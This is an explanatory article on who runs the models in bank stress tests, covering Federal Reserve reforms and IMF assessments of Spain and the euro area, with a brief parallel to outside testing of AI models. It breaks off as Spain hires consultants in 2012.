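# Who runs the models in a stress test: supervisors, banks or both, and the parallel with testing AI models

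## What a bank stress test is and who can run its models

A bank stress test is a calculation of how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital it would have left afterwards. A public authority, usually a central bank or a banking supervisor, sets out a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over the next two or three years. Some authorities then calculate for themselves how that path would affect the bank's loans, trading positions and income, some leave the calculation to the banks, and several do both.

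Banks were the first to run stress tests, in the early 1990s, mainly for their own risk management. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began the first tests of whole banking systems in 1999, according to *Stress-testing banks* (Baudino, Goetschmann and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of practice in four jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute in Basel. The practice spread after the financial crisis of 2007–09, during which American and European authorities needed to know quickly which banks were short of capital.

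### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and borrowed money, which it must repay in full even if the loans go bad. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and consists of what they paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. When a borrower fails to repay, capital absorbs the loss first, and depositors and lenders are at risk only once it has run out.

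Every bank expects some of its borrowers to default and sets money aside in advance, as provisions. *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a Toronto Centre primer for financial supervisors, distinguishes these expected losses from losses beyond them, which capital is there to cover. Authorities also care how much capital banks have because a bank that has lost most of it tends to cut back its lending, and if many banks do so at once, a recession gets worse.

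A bank needs more capital if it has more loans or riskier ones, so supervisors look at a capital ratio instead of an amount. The numerator is common equity tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, which consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. The denominator is risk-weighted assets, in which each asset counts at a percentage that reflects its risk. For example, a loan of 100 with a weight of 50% adds 50.

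CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The 32 large banks in the US test of 2026 started with a combined CET1 ratio of 12.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, projected that the test's hypothetical recession would push the ratio down to 11.2% before it recovered to 12.7%. The mandatory minimum is 4.5%, and according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* (2026), no bank came within 2 percentage points of it.

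### From a scenario to a ratio

A scenario is an assumed path for the economy and markets. Authorities normally use at least a baseline, which follows the expected course of the economy, and an adverse scenario, which is severe but plausible. The scenarios don't include bank losses, so models have to estimate them, for example by translating a rise in unemployment into a number of unpaid mortgages at a particular bank.

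For loans, most models work through two quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers who stop paying in a given year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover from them, after it has sold the house or whatever else secured the debt. Multiply the two by the amount lent and the result is the year's loss:

Loan loss = loans × PD × LGD

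A modeller estimates from past data how the probability of default and the loss given default moved with unemployment, growth or property prices, then enters the scenario's values to project loan losses. Other models revalue trading positions at the scenario's market prices and project interest income, fees and costs. Income needs almost as much care as losses, because a rise in interest rates in the scenario may increase a bank's projected interest income enough to offset its loan losses. Baudino and colleagues report that authorities typically restrict such gains.

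In the last step, the tester adds income to the bank's starting CET1 capital, subtracts losses, and divides the result by risk-weighted assets at the end of the period to get the final capital ratio. The fall in the ratio from start to finish is the capital depletion. Risk-weighted assets can grow in a recession because borrowers look riskier, so the ratio can fall more than the losses alone would cause.

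Many of these calculations assume a static balance sheet, meaning that the bank's size and mix of business stay the same throughout the scenario. The bank replaces each loan that matures with a similar one, and it neither shrinks nor raises new capital. Under the European Banking Authority's draft rules for the next European exercise, *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), banks may not even count a sale that they have agreed but not completed by the reference date. No real bank would keep its balance sheet fixed for three years, but the assumption makes results easier to compare between banks and easier for supervisors to check, as the Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) explains. The Committee, in which supervisors from the main economies agree common standards, found its members split between this approach and a dynamic balance sheet, which lets the bank change as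 the scenario unfolds.

### Five jobs, and four ways to share them

Besides running the models, somebody in a stress test must write the scenario, supply the data on the bank, check the results, and act on them, for instance by requiring more capital. The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), call for banks and authorities to assign responsibilities for a very similar set of tasks.

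Baudino and colleagues define a top-down test as one that a public authority performs with its own data, scenarios, assumptions and models. They define a bottom-up test as one that a bank performs with its own framework, either within a system-wide exercise or on scenarios and assumptions that the authority provides. These definitions cover several tasks that are better considered separately. Data come largely from the banks in every design. The Federal Reserve's test is top-down because the Federal Reserve runs the models, but it uses figures that the banks report (Federal Reserve, 2026).

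Two further designs lie between these. In a constrained bottom-up test, the banks run their own models but the authority sets a common method, with caps, floors and prescribed formulas. The European Banking Authority's test is the best-known example. In a hybrid test, some results come from the banks' models and some from the authority's, or both estimate the same thing and the authority combines their results. The Toronto Centre describes several versions of the hybrid test. The supervisor can calculate probabilities of default and losses given default and have the banks apply them to their own loans, as the Mexican authority has done. It can also let the banks make these estimates within a range it sets, or revise the banks' results afterwards.

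| Design | Writes the scenario | Supplies the data | Runs the models | Checks the results | Acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Authority | Mostly banks | Authority | Authority, on its own models | Authority |
| Bottom-up | Authority | Banks | Banks | Authority, on the banks' work | Authority |
| Constrained bottom-up | Authority | Banks | Banks, within the authority's method | Authority, on the banks' work | Authority |
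| Hybrid | Authority | Mostly banks | Both | Authority, on both | Authority |

Almost all the differences are in the column for the models, but who runs the models also affects what has to be checked. When banks run them, the supervisor must review the submissions, which supervisors call quality assurance. It may also run its own challenger model to test the bank's figure, not to replace it. When the authority runs the models, someone has to check its work, and Baudino and colleagues want that review to be as rigorous as the one supervisors apply to banks' models, above all where the results are binding.

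The "authority" can also be several bodies. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board and the European Central Bank develop the adverse scenario, the European Banking Authority sets the method, and supervisors check the results and decide what to do about them.

The terms in the table are not used the same way everywhere. The Basel Committee found that some jurisdictions use "top-down" and "bottom-up" to describe the data rather than who runs the models, so that a top-down test starts from aggregate figures and a bottom-up test from detailed ones. An authority that runs its own models on individual loans is doing a bottom-up test by that definition, but a top-down test by the one used here. The Committee's 2026 guidelines avoid this ambiguity by using the terms "supervisor-run" and "bank-run". The categories also overlap. The EBA describes its exercise as constrained bottom-up with some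 top-down elements, since it prescribes the parameters for fee income and for losses on government debt. Those parts could reasonably be classed as hybrid.

### One bank, two answers

A small invented bank shows how much can depend on the choice. It has CET1 capital of 14 and risk-weighted assets of 100, so its CET1 ratio starts at 14%. It has lent 120 and earns 1 before loan losses in each of the three years. It pays no tax, and its balance sheet is static, so the full 120 is exposed to default each year and risk-weighted assets stay at 100.

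Given the same scenario from the authority, the supervisor's model estimates a probability of default (PD) of 4% a year and a loss given default (LGD) of 40%, while the bank's own model estimates a PD of 3% a year and an LGD of 35%.

| | Supervisor's model | Bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan loss in one year | 120 × 4% × 40% = 1.92 | 120 × 3% × 35% = 1.26 |
| Loan loss over three years | 5.76 | 3.78 |
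| Income over three years | 3 | 3 |
| Final CET1 capital | 14 + 3 − 5.76 = 11.24 | 14 + 3 − 3.78 = 13.22 |
| Final CET1 ratio | 11.24% | 13.22% |
| Capital depletion | 2.76 points | 0.78 points |

The bank and the recession are identical in both columns. Only the party running the model differs.

The bank's PD is one point lower than the supervisor's, and its LGD is five points lower. Neither estimate looks outlandish, but because the two are multiplied, the bank's losses come out about a third smaller. The effect on depletion is larger. Income covers the first 3 of losses in either case, so capital falls by 2.76 on the supervisor's estimates and 0.78 on the bank's, a ratio of about three and a half to one. An authority that turned depletion directly into a capital requirement would set it at 2.76% of this bank's risk-weighted assets using the supervisor's model, or 0.78% using the bank's.

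Hybrid designs give results in between. If the supervisor fixes the LGD at 40% and accepts the bank's PD of 3%, losses are 4.32 and the final ratio is 12.68%. If it instead averages the two final ratios, the result is 12.23%.

An outsider who sees only the results cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. The bank may have reached 13.22% because it knows that its borrowers have steady jobs and put down large deposits on their homes, which a model fitted to the whole market would miss. Or it may have reached the same figure by fitting its own model to a run of good years.

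### What to judge the designs by

Four criteria recur in the arguments about who should run the models: cost, expertise, comparability and firm-specific detail.

Stress tests strain the resources of both authorities and banks, whichever design an authority picks. The Basel Committee's 2017 report drew on a survey of 31 authorities, nearly all of which named adequate resources as one of their greatest challenges. Banks reported trouble keeping enough suitable staff. In a bank-run test, the authority does less modelling but has to answer banks' questions about the rules and chase errors in their data. The difference in workload between designs shows most clearly in the number of scenarios. At the time of the 2018 comparison, the European Central Bank used up to four adverse scenarios in a top-down test of the whole system, and only one in the bottom-up test of individual banks. Baudino and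 colleagues explain that a second adverse scenario would have been an operational challenge with more than 100 banks taking part, and could have lowered the quality of the exercise.

The Basel Committee's guidelines list credit, market and liquidity risk, capital rules, accounting, modelling and project management among the expertise a stress test needs. In a top-down test, the authority must have all of this expertise in-house or hire it. In a bottom-up test, the authority can draw on the banks' specialists, but it still needs enough skill to recognise a bad answer. If a bank struggles to produce the numbers, the authority also learns something about how well the bank understands its own risks.

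Top-down tests are clearly better for comparing banks, because they apply the same models to every bank. When banks run their own models, two banks with identical loans can report different losses, and a reader cannot easily tell whether differences between banks come from risk or method. Common rules reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

Banks have the advantage on firm-specific detail. The Toronto Centre prefers bottom-up tests for large and complex institutions because a bank can use proprietary information on its exposures, its hedges (positions that offset a loss elsewhere) and the way it manages risk. An authority's model may leave some of that out. That detail also makes a bank's results hard to verify, so an authority that relies on them often faces higher costs.

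The incentive of whoever runs the model affects all four. The invented bank would much rather report 13.22% than 11.24%. Baudino and colleagues refer to research on the possibility that banks in bottom-up tests tilt their projections so that they can pay more out to shareholders. A bank could do this without falsifying anything, by choosing whichever of several defensible models gives the mildest results.

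An authority that runs the models has incentives too, since its reputation is at stake when it publishes the results. If it reveals its models in detail, banks may copy them and neglect their own risk management, or arrange their business to look good on those models. Baudino and colleagues also cite a warning from Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, about a "model monoculture", in which banks and supervisors all rely on the same model and so share its mistakes.

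AI testing has developed a similar division of labour. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find and exploit security flaws in software. The developer, the company that builds the model, can run the test, and so can an outside body. Outside bodies include independent evaluators and AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which are government bodies that test advanced models. As with bank stress tests, someone has to decide whether the outside body should run its own tests, check the developer's, or do some of each.

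## The Federal Reserve's test, run on the supervisor's own models

The first American stress test was partly a joint effort between regulators and banks. Early in 2009, while investors doubted that the country's largest banks could survive the financial crisis, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 of them. Regulators estimated a range of loss rates for each type of loan, discussed each bank's exposures with it, and reviewed its data and modelling assumptions. They required ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine raised their share privately within the six months allowed. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor, describes the test from experience in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

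The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular stress tests, and the Federal Reserve built its own models for them. The Fed now tests banks with at least $250 billion in assets every year and generally tests those with $100 billion to $250 billion every other year.

### From bank data to a capital buffer

The Federal Reserve has to give banks its scenario, which sets a path for 28 economic and financial variables, by 15 February. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, while house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Banks supply the other input through the FR Y-14 reports, which they file monthly, quarterly and annually. These reports cover their loans, securities and trading positions in detail, often item by item.

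The Federal Reserve uses 21 component models to turn these inputs into capital ratios for the next nine quarters, according to *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposed rule behind the current reforms. Some of these models estimate credit losses, some market losses and some net revenue, and the rest combine the results.

For most types of loan, the Federal Reserve projects each quarter's losses by multiplying PD, LGD and the balance it expects the borrower to owe at default. The balance matters most for credit lines, because a borrower in trouble may draw more before defaulting. For some consumer loans, the Fed projects the share of balances that banks will write off, based on how write-offs moved with the economy in the past.

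Loan losses reduce a bank's income through provisions. In the model, each quarter's provision equals that quarter's losses plus the change in the allowance (the money already set aside for losses) needed to cover expected losses over the next four quarters. Income therefore falls before most of the defaults happen.

For banks with large trading operations, the Federal Reserve estimates trading losses by applying a set of sudden market moves, called the global market shock, to the positions and sensitivities each bank reports. The test counts the whole loss in the first quarter. Banks with large trading or custody businesses also take a loss from the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most after that shock.

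Revenue offsets these losses, and expenses add to them. The Federal Reserve projects eight components of interest income, seven of interest expense, six of other income and three of other expenses, mostly from the bank's characteristics and the state of the economy. It separately projects operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems.

The last models add all this up, allow for tax, and combine the result with the bank's starting capital. They assume a static balance sheet, so that a bank cannot "shrink to health" by cutting its lending, and keep risk-weighted assets the same apart from some technical adjustments. The largest fall in the CET1 ratio then goes into the stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve introduced in 2020:

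Stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, as a share of risk-weighted assets

The buffer comes on top of the 4.5% minimum and cannot go below 2.5%. Suppose the invented bank from the earlier example, with risk-weighted assets of 100, plans dividends of 0.4 over the next year. On the supervisor's model its buffer is 2.76 + 0.4 = 3.16%. On its own model the sum is 1.18%, so the 2.5% floor applies. The floor cuts the gap between the two buffers from 1.98 percentage points to 0.66, so the choice of model matters less for a bank with small projected losses than for one with large losses.

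### One mortgage portfolio, two banks

A simplified mortgage model with only two kinds of loan shows what it means to apply the same model to every bank. Over the whole scenario, 3% of borrowers who made a large down payment default, and the lender loses 20% of each defaulted loan, for a loss rate of 0.6%. Among borrowers who made a small down payment, 10% default and the lender loses 40%, for a loss rate of 4%. Two invented banks hold identical portfolios.

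| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans with a large down payment | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loans with a small down payment | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss on the common model | $230 million | $230 million |
| Loss on the bank's own model | $230 million | $170 million |

Bank B's own figure is lower because it expects 7% of its riskier borrowers to default, not 10%. It phones borrowers as soon as they miss a payment and renegotiates early. The common model has no variable for how a bank treats late payers, so it gives Bank B the same loss as Bank A.

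Bank B can still lower its projected loss by changing what it holds. If it replaced $3 billion of its riskier loans with safer ones, the common model would project a loss of $128 million. The Federal Reserve's actual models work the same way but use many more loan characteristics. The Federal Reserve estimates many of these models on loan-level data pooled from all the banks, and argues that a common model can capture real differences in risk if the data are detailed enough.

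### What the modelling principles give up

The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) contains seven principles for its models. The models' projections should be independent of the banks' own, forward-looking, consistent and comparable across banks, simple where appropriate, robust and stable, conservative, and able to capture the effect of severe stress.

Independence means that the Federal Reserve uses the banks' portfolio data but avoids their models and estimates as far as possible. Several respondents to the draft statement wanted the Federal Reserve to rely more on banks' models. One suggested using the Federal Reserve's models for the test that the Dodd-Frank Act requires and the banks' models for the capital review that could then restrict dividends. But another argued that banks' models had failed in the financial crisis and needed a strong outside check.

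The Board kept using its own models. It cited studies in which banks' models often produced materially different loss estimates for the same portfolios, so banks with similar risks could face different capital requirements. This is a strong argument for comparability, but it doesn't establish that the Federal Reserve's estimate is more accurate for any particular bank. In the mortgage example, Bank B may well be right about its borrowers.

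The Federal Reserve also tries to minimise firm-specific fixed effects, which are terms that raise or lower a bank's projections based on its own past record. It wants the models to work for events that have never happened, and a bank's good record may be a poor guide to those. Under its principle of conservatism, it chooses among reasonable approaches the one that projects higher losses or lower revenue. Barr defends this as compensation for what the test leaves out, such as how trouble spreads when several large banks are under stress at once.

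The Federal Reserve accepts that its models do not capture every peculiarity of a bank, or its future strategy and planned capital actions. The models include some firm-specific detail, but only through rules that apply to every bank in the same position. For example, the Federal Reserve already adjusted its credit card model for contracts under which a private partner shares a bank's revenue and losses, and for the 2026 test it extended the adjustment to agreements that share profits. It also links projected pay to the share of pay that a bank gives in commissions and stock, since a firm that pays this way has different costs from an ordinary lender.

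The test's independence from the banks also has exceptions. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve stopped counting governments rated AA- or better as possible largest counterparties, and it uses banks' internal ratings to decide which governments qualify for this exclusion. Where the banks disagree, it takes the median rating, so no single bank can decide the result in its own favour.

### Why large banks also run their own tests

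The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to run their own stress tests periodically, and the Federal Reserve makes them use its scenarios. The Federal Reserve uses the results to judge whether a bank has enough capital and where its risks lie, but not to set the buffer. It also expects the exercise to improve the bank's capital planning. A bank that only received the supervisor's figure could pass every year without learning to calculate its own losses.

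Before 2020, supervisors reviewed each bank's own projections as part of a wider assessment of its capital planning that could lead to direct restrictions. The Board could object to a weak plan and limit the bank's payments to shareholders, even if the bank had enough capital on the Federal Reserve's models. Banks complained that this judgement was subjective. When the Board created the buffer, it dropped the objection and moved the assessment into ordinary supervisory examinations.

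Bank B's lower figure may come from good work with late payers or from an optimistic model, and an examiner would need to see its records to know which. For years, the Federal Reserve declined to discuss gaps between the two sets of results privately in any detail. One respondent to the 2019 statement asked for confidential talks whenever the results diverged, and the Board refused on the grounds that no bank should know more about the test than other banks or the public.

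The Federal Reserve has since softened its position. In 2025, it proposed changing its policy on what it may tell a bank about that bank's own results. *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, wants examiners and banks to have "open dialogue" about relevant findings from banks' internal tests and sees "tremendous value in comparing notes".

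The banks' projections can also be a check on the Federal Reserve. Since 2020, most large banks have followed an accounting standard that requires them to set aside money for the losses they expect over a loan's whole life, while the Federal Reserve's model looks only four quarters ahead. The Board defends its simpler method partly on the grounds that total provisions in its test are close to those the banks project. Barr (2025) disagrees in his dissent from the reforms, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, saying that leaving out the standard results in much lower capital.

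### Staff, data and validation

The Federal Reserve has to maintain the models it runs. It re-estimates them each year with new data, and an independent unit within the Fed reviews and validates them. The Fed tells banks when their data are deficient and lets them correct the problem. If it still cannot model a portfolio because data are missing, it applies a conservative loss rate, which gives banks a good reason to file their data properly.

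Under its 2019 statement, the Federal Reserve normally phased in a new model over two years if it would change any bank's CET1 ratio by 0.5 percentage points or more. This kept a model change from moving the results too sharply in one year, but it also meant that a known weakness could partly remain for an extra year.

According to RegReport's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025), the Federal Reserve planned to cut staff in its supervision and regulation division by 30% by the end of 2026. The cut applies to the whole division, which does more than run the stress test. Barr said that building up the division's capacity had taken nearly a decade after the financial crisis. He also doubted that existing staff could publish the models and scenarios for comment each year, answer the comments, and still run the test on time.

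### Should the supervisor publish its models?

From 2019, the Federal Reserve described the general structure of each model and listed its main variables, but it did not publish the equations and coefficients. Banks could tell that unemployment affected projected card losses, for example, but they could not reproduce the calculation. They complained for years that the test was subjective and onerous, and in 2024 their trade associations sued.

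The Federal Reserve now argues that publishing lets the public hold it to account, allows academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements, helps banks plan their capital, and makes it easier for investors to judge each bank's risks. Planning matters beyond the banks' own convenience, because a bank that doesn't know how the test will treat a new line of lending may hold back from worthwhile loans.

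Bowman particularly emphasizes errors in the models. When the Board postponed new buffers in February 2026, she said that public feedback would give it a chance to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". Morgan Stanley's case supports her. In 2025, the bank asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer, and the Board agreed to recalculate it. That decision led to two of the changes to the models for the 2026 test. One is the new treatment of highly rated governments, and the other lowers the assumed losses on loans that banks carry at market value, to reflect past recoveries more closely. Morgan Stanley, which had money at stake, had found problems that the Federal Reserve's own review had left in place.

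This example fits Barr's main worry about the comment process. Morgan Stanley had good reason to question assumptions that raised its buffer, but no reason to report any that lowered it. Barr expects most bank comments to follow this pattern. If the Federal Reserve corrects the errors that banks report, and nobody reports the others, the models will become more lenient even if each correction is justified. He calls this a "one-way ratchet". Academics or public interest groups could argue for stricter assumptions, but they would lack a bank's data and its financial interest in the answer.

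Barr's other objection is that banks will use the published models to choose their assets. In the mortgage example, the model applies the same 4% loss rate to every loan with a small down payment, wherever the house is. A bank that knows this could look for borrowers where house prices swing the most, charge them higher interest, and hold no more capital than for a safer loan of the same type. The concern is not purely theoretical, since Barr objects that the proposed mortgage model reduces regional variation in losses.

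Banks have already done something like this without seeing the equations. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr says they were not credible protection, because a bank would have found them too expensive to renew once a real recession had begun. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

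This example is the best evidence that banks respond to the test, but it can support either side of the debate over secrecy. Keeping the equations private did not prevent the hedges, because a bank only needed to know the general shape of the scenario, and it was left to supervisors to stop them. But publishing the equations would show banks many more places where the model underestimates risk, and trades that exploit some of them may be harder for an examiner to spot than a recession hedge. According to Barr, the Board acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of that increase, which neither has measured.

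Publishing the models could also make banks more alike. Barr, like Daniel Tarullo, fears a "model monoculture". If the models were too lenient on one kind of asset, many banks might buy it at once, concentrating risk across the system. The banks' own tests could guard against this, but only if they remain independent. If a bank copies the published equations into its internal test, the examiner has no independent estimate to compare with the Fed's.

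Another danger is that the models gradually stop changing. Barr recalls that the supervisory stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, became formulaic before 2008 and missed the companies' growing risks. Annual notice and comment slows every material change to the models, while banks can create new products at any time.

Barr would remove the problem by separating the test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set the buffers high enough to keep total capital the same, and the Federal Reserve could keep its models private and change them freely because they would no longer determine a legal requirement. The buffers would be less tailored, which Barr proposes to make up for in exceptional cases with individual capital orders. His proposal shows how much of the pressure to publish the models comes from using the results to set capital,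 since a bank has less reason to fight over an equation that does not change its capital.

### What the Board proposed and what became final

In October 2025, the Board published full documentation of the models, including the equations, coefficients, assumptions, known limitations and alternatives, and asked for comments. It proposed to do this every year, to consult on the scenarios and any material model changes, and to answer substantive comments before making those changes. To allow time for this, it proposed to start the test from banks' positions on 30 September instead of 31 December. The June results would then be based on balance sheets about nine months old instead of six.

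The Board also proposed changing the models. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by roughly one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Board expected a new revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If he is right, the reform would make the test less independent of the banks as well as less secret.

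While the Board considered the comments, it ran the 2026 test mostly on the 2025 models and froze existing buffers until 2027. American Banker reported that banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but that the results changed no bank's requirement. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saw this as the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze shows that consultation can delay the use of new results, but one transition year is weak evidence about how the process will work once it is routine.

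The Fed finalized the reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr opposed them. Earlier that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions in the final framework came from public comments.

The two final rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement as summarised in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The Board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material model changes, and it has set the models for the 2027 test. Banks with large trading operations will face two global market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the larger loss. This reduces what a bank can gain by preparing for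 one particular shock, but it does not address the published equations.

From 2028, the buffer will use the average of a bank's two most recent results. The Federal Reserve chose that date so that both results would come from models that had been open to comment. It expects the reforms together to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, without materially changing total requirements. On 3 December 2026, the bank associations told the court that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

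## IMF country assessments, and three estimates for Spain's banks in 2012

International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff visit a member country, estimate how its banks would come through a recession, and publish an assessment with recommendations. The national authorities then decide how to respond. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the IMF cannot make banks send it data or hold more capital.

The IMF and the World Bank assess countries' financial systems under the Financial Sector Assessment Program. By mid-2018 they had completed 346 assessments in 173 jurisdictions, with stress tests for every participating country, according to Baudino and colleagues. The tests are only part of an assessment. The team that went to Spain in 2012 had 17 members, seven of them external consultants, and made two visits totalling five weeks. In that time it also examined how Spain supervised its insurers, securities markets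 and payment systems, according to the IMF's *Spain* (2012). The program's assessments judge financial systems as a whole and do not cover risks specific to one institution, such as poor asset quality or fraud.

### How a visiting team gets its numbers

In an IMF assessment, IMF staff and the national authority can each run their own top-down models, and the banks can run their own models, all on the same scenario. If the results differ, the scenario can't be the reason, so staff can check whether the tests covered the same banks, started from the same accounts, treated income and tax alike, and used similar loss rates. Any gap that remains gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the choice of model.

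How much of this the IMF can do depends on what data the country will share. In the euro area in 2025, IMF staff ran their own models on the supervisor's bank-by-bank reports. In Indonesia, they tested 105 commercial banks using figures from the national authorities, and took data on corporate borrowers from public sources. The resulting paper, *Financial Sector Assessment Program-Technical Note on Stress Testing and Systemic Risk Analysis*, acknowledges that the work depended heavily on the authorities' data and warns that the results are not directly comparable with the authorities' own.

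In Spain, the supervisory data were confidential, and the central bank, the Banco de España, did the calculations. It ran an IMF model and one of its own, following guidelines from the IMF team. The IMF benefited from detailed data this way, but it relied on the institution whose supervision it was assessing.

A team without access to supervisory data must rely on published accounts and market prices. A bank's accounts show its capital, income, provisions and how many of its loans have gone bad, which is enough for a rough estimate of losses. They include little information on the collateral behind particular loans or how often the bank has eased terms for borrowers who would otherwise have defaulted.

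### Reading losses from share prices

Market prices for listed banks are available without anyone's permission. In Spain, the IMF used them in systemic contingent claims analysis, a method that works backwards from a bank's market value to the losses that investors expect.

The method treats the shares as a claim on whatever is left after the bank has paid its debts. Suppose a bank owes 95, and in a year its assets are equally likely to be worth 115 or 85. In the good case, the shareholders keep 20 and the creditors are paid in full. In the bad case, the shareholders get nothing and the creditors lose 10. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the shares are worth 10 today and the creditors' expected loss is 5.

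An analyst can't see the future value of a bank's assets, but can see its share price, how much that price moves, and how much the bank owes. The analyst finds the asset value and volatility that fit these figures and uses them to calculate the expected loss. The systemic version estimates losses for several banks jointly, because banks tend to get into trouble at the same time.

The IMF estimated that, in the worst 5% of outcomes, seven large Spanish banks would jointly lose an average of €0.3 billion in its baseline and more than €14 billion in a severe recession. Even after the larger loss, the banks' capital stayed well above every threshold in the test. The IMF took this as validation of its other results, but it's a weak check on the former savings banks that already depended on state support, where most of the capital shortfall was. The seven banks made up about 40% of the system and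 came mainly from the groups of internationally active and private-sector banks. Investors who doubted the banks' accounts in 2012 also had no better data of their own to use in pricing the shares.

### The euro area in 2025

The euro area assessment better shows what the IMF can do with good data. IMF staff had supervisory reports for 109 large banks and tested 95, leaving out 14 because of gaps in the data or unusual business models. They started from the banks' positions at the end of 2024 and projected three years ahead, assuming a static balance sheet, according to the IMF's *Stress Testing the Banking Sector* (2025).

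The team used two adverse scenarios. In one, geopolitical conflict and trade wars disrupt production, euro area output falls by 3% in 2025, and central banks raise interest rates to contain inflation. In the other, there is a global recession with distress in government debt markets, and central banks ease policy. Higher and lower rates affect a bank's interest income differently, so a bank that looked safe in one scenario might not in the other.

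In both scenarios, only a few banks fell below their minimum capital requirements, but a much larger share used up some of the buffers they hold above those minimums. The main cause was loans going bad, which raised both provisions and risk-weighted assets, and the damage was greatest in the second year. The seven largest global banks started with less capital than the others and lost the most. Investment banks and asset managers were the most resilient. The IMF published these results for the whole sample and for four types of bank, but not for individual banks.

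The assessment also covered how trouble spreads between institutions. For the global banks, the IMF estimated that an initial market shock could cause further losses of up to twice its size, as worried clients left and funding became more expensive. In another test, forced sales by investment funds and similar firms cut the banks' average liquidity coverage ratio by almost 50 percentage points. This ratio compares easily sold assets with the cash a bank might have to pay out over 30 days. The average was 158% at the end of 2024, so most banks could absorb the fall. A bank running its own stress test would struggle to model such effects, because it can't see the other banks' books.

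At the same time, the banks were running their own models for the EU-wide test. They projected losses of €628 billion in the adverse scenario, €80 billion more than in 2023, according to the European Central Bank's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025). The IMF completed its paper on 3 July, about a month before those results came out, so it could not reconcile the two sets of figures. It did warn that they would not match, partly because the banks had restated their starting positions to reflect EU capital rules that took effect in January 2025, while the IMF kept to the old rules. The IMF concedes that this "blurs the comparison". The scenarios and models also differed, so a gap between the two results would be weak evidence of whose loss estimates were better.

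The IMF recommended that the European Central Bank use more scenarios in its own testing. The ECB was already running top-down models alongside the banks' test. Its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, acknowledged in *Stress testing at the ECB* (2025) that the banks' test by design leaves out some of the ways shocks spread.

### Spain in 2012: the IMF's estimate

The IMF's estimate for Spain was the first of three within four months that covered largely the same banks. Spain's property boom had collapsed, but loans to builders and property companies were still about 37% of GDP at the end of 2011, and unemployment had reached 24%. The savings banks were in the worst trouble, and interventions, mergers and takeovers had reduced them from 45 to 11. In May 2012, the fourth-largest bank, BFA-Bankia, asked the government for €19 billion.

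The IMF's tests covered banks holding more than 96% of the domestic sector's assets, and ran over 2012 and 2013. In the severe scenario, the cumulative shock to GDP was 5.7 percentage points and house prices fell by another 23%. The tests measured the result by the core tier 1 ratio, the forerunner of the CET1 ratio. The largest banks came through comfortably. The savings banks that had received state support or were held by the state's bank rescue fund would have lost almost all of their €27 billion of core capital.

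The IMF then calculated what it would cost to bring every bank back up to a given ratio. The cost was €37 billion for a ratio of 7% and €45 billion for 8%. News reports, such as ForexLive's, gave the IMF's estimate as €40 billion, which lies between the two but doesn't show that the answer depends on the threshold.

The IMF acknowledged that the tests made no explicit allowance for lender forbearance, the practice of easing a struggling borrower's terms so that the loan does not count as bad, because it had no comparable data on forbearance across banks. It also noted that Bankia's restructuring had revealed costs that no stress test could have included. It concluded that stress tests could indicate the size of the problem, but that more detailed checks should supplement them, especially where public money was at stake.

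### Why Spain hired consultants

The government had already ordered an external analysis of the whole sector in May 2012, and the Banco de España hired two consultancies, Oliver Wyman and Roland Berger, to make separate estimates of the banks' capital needs.

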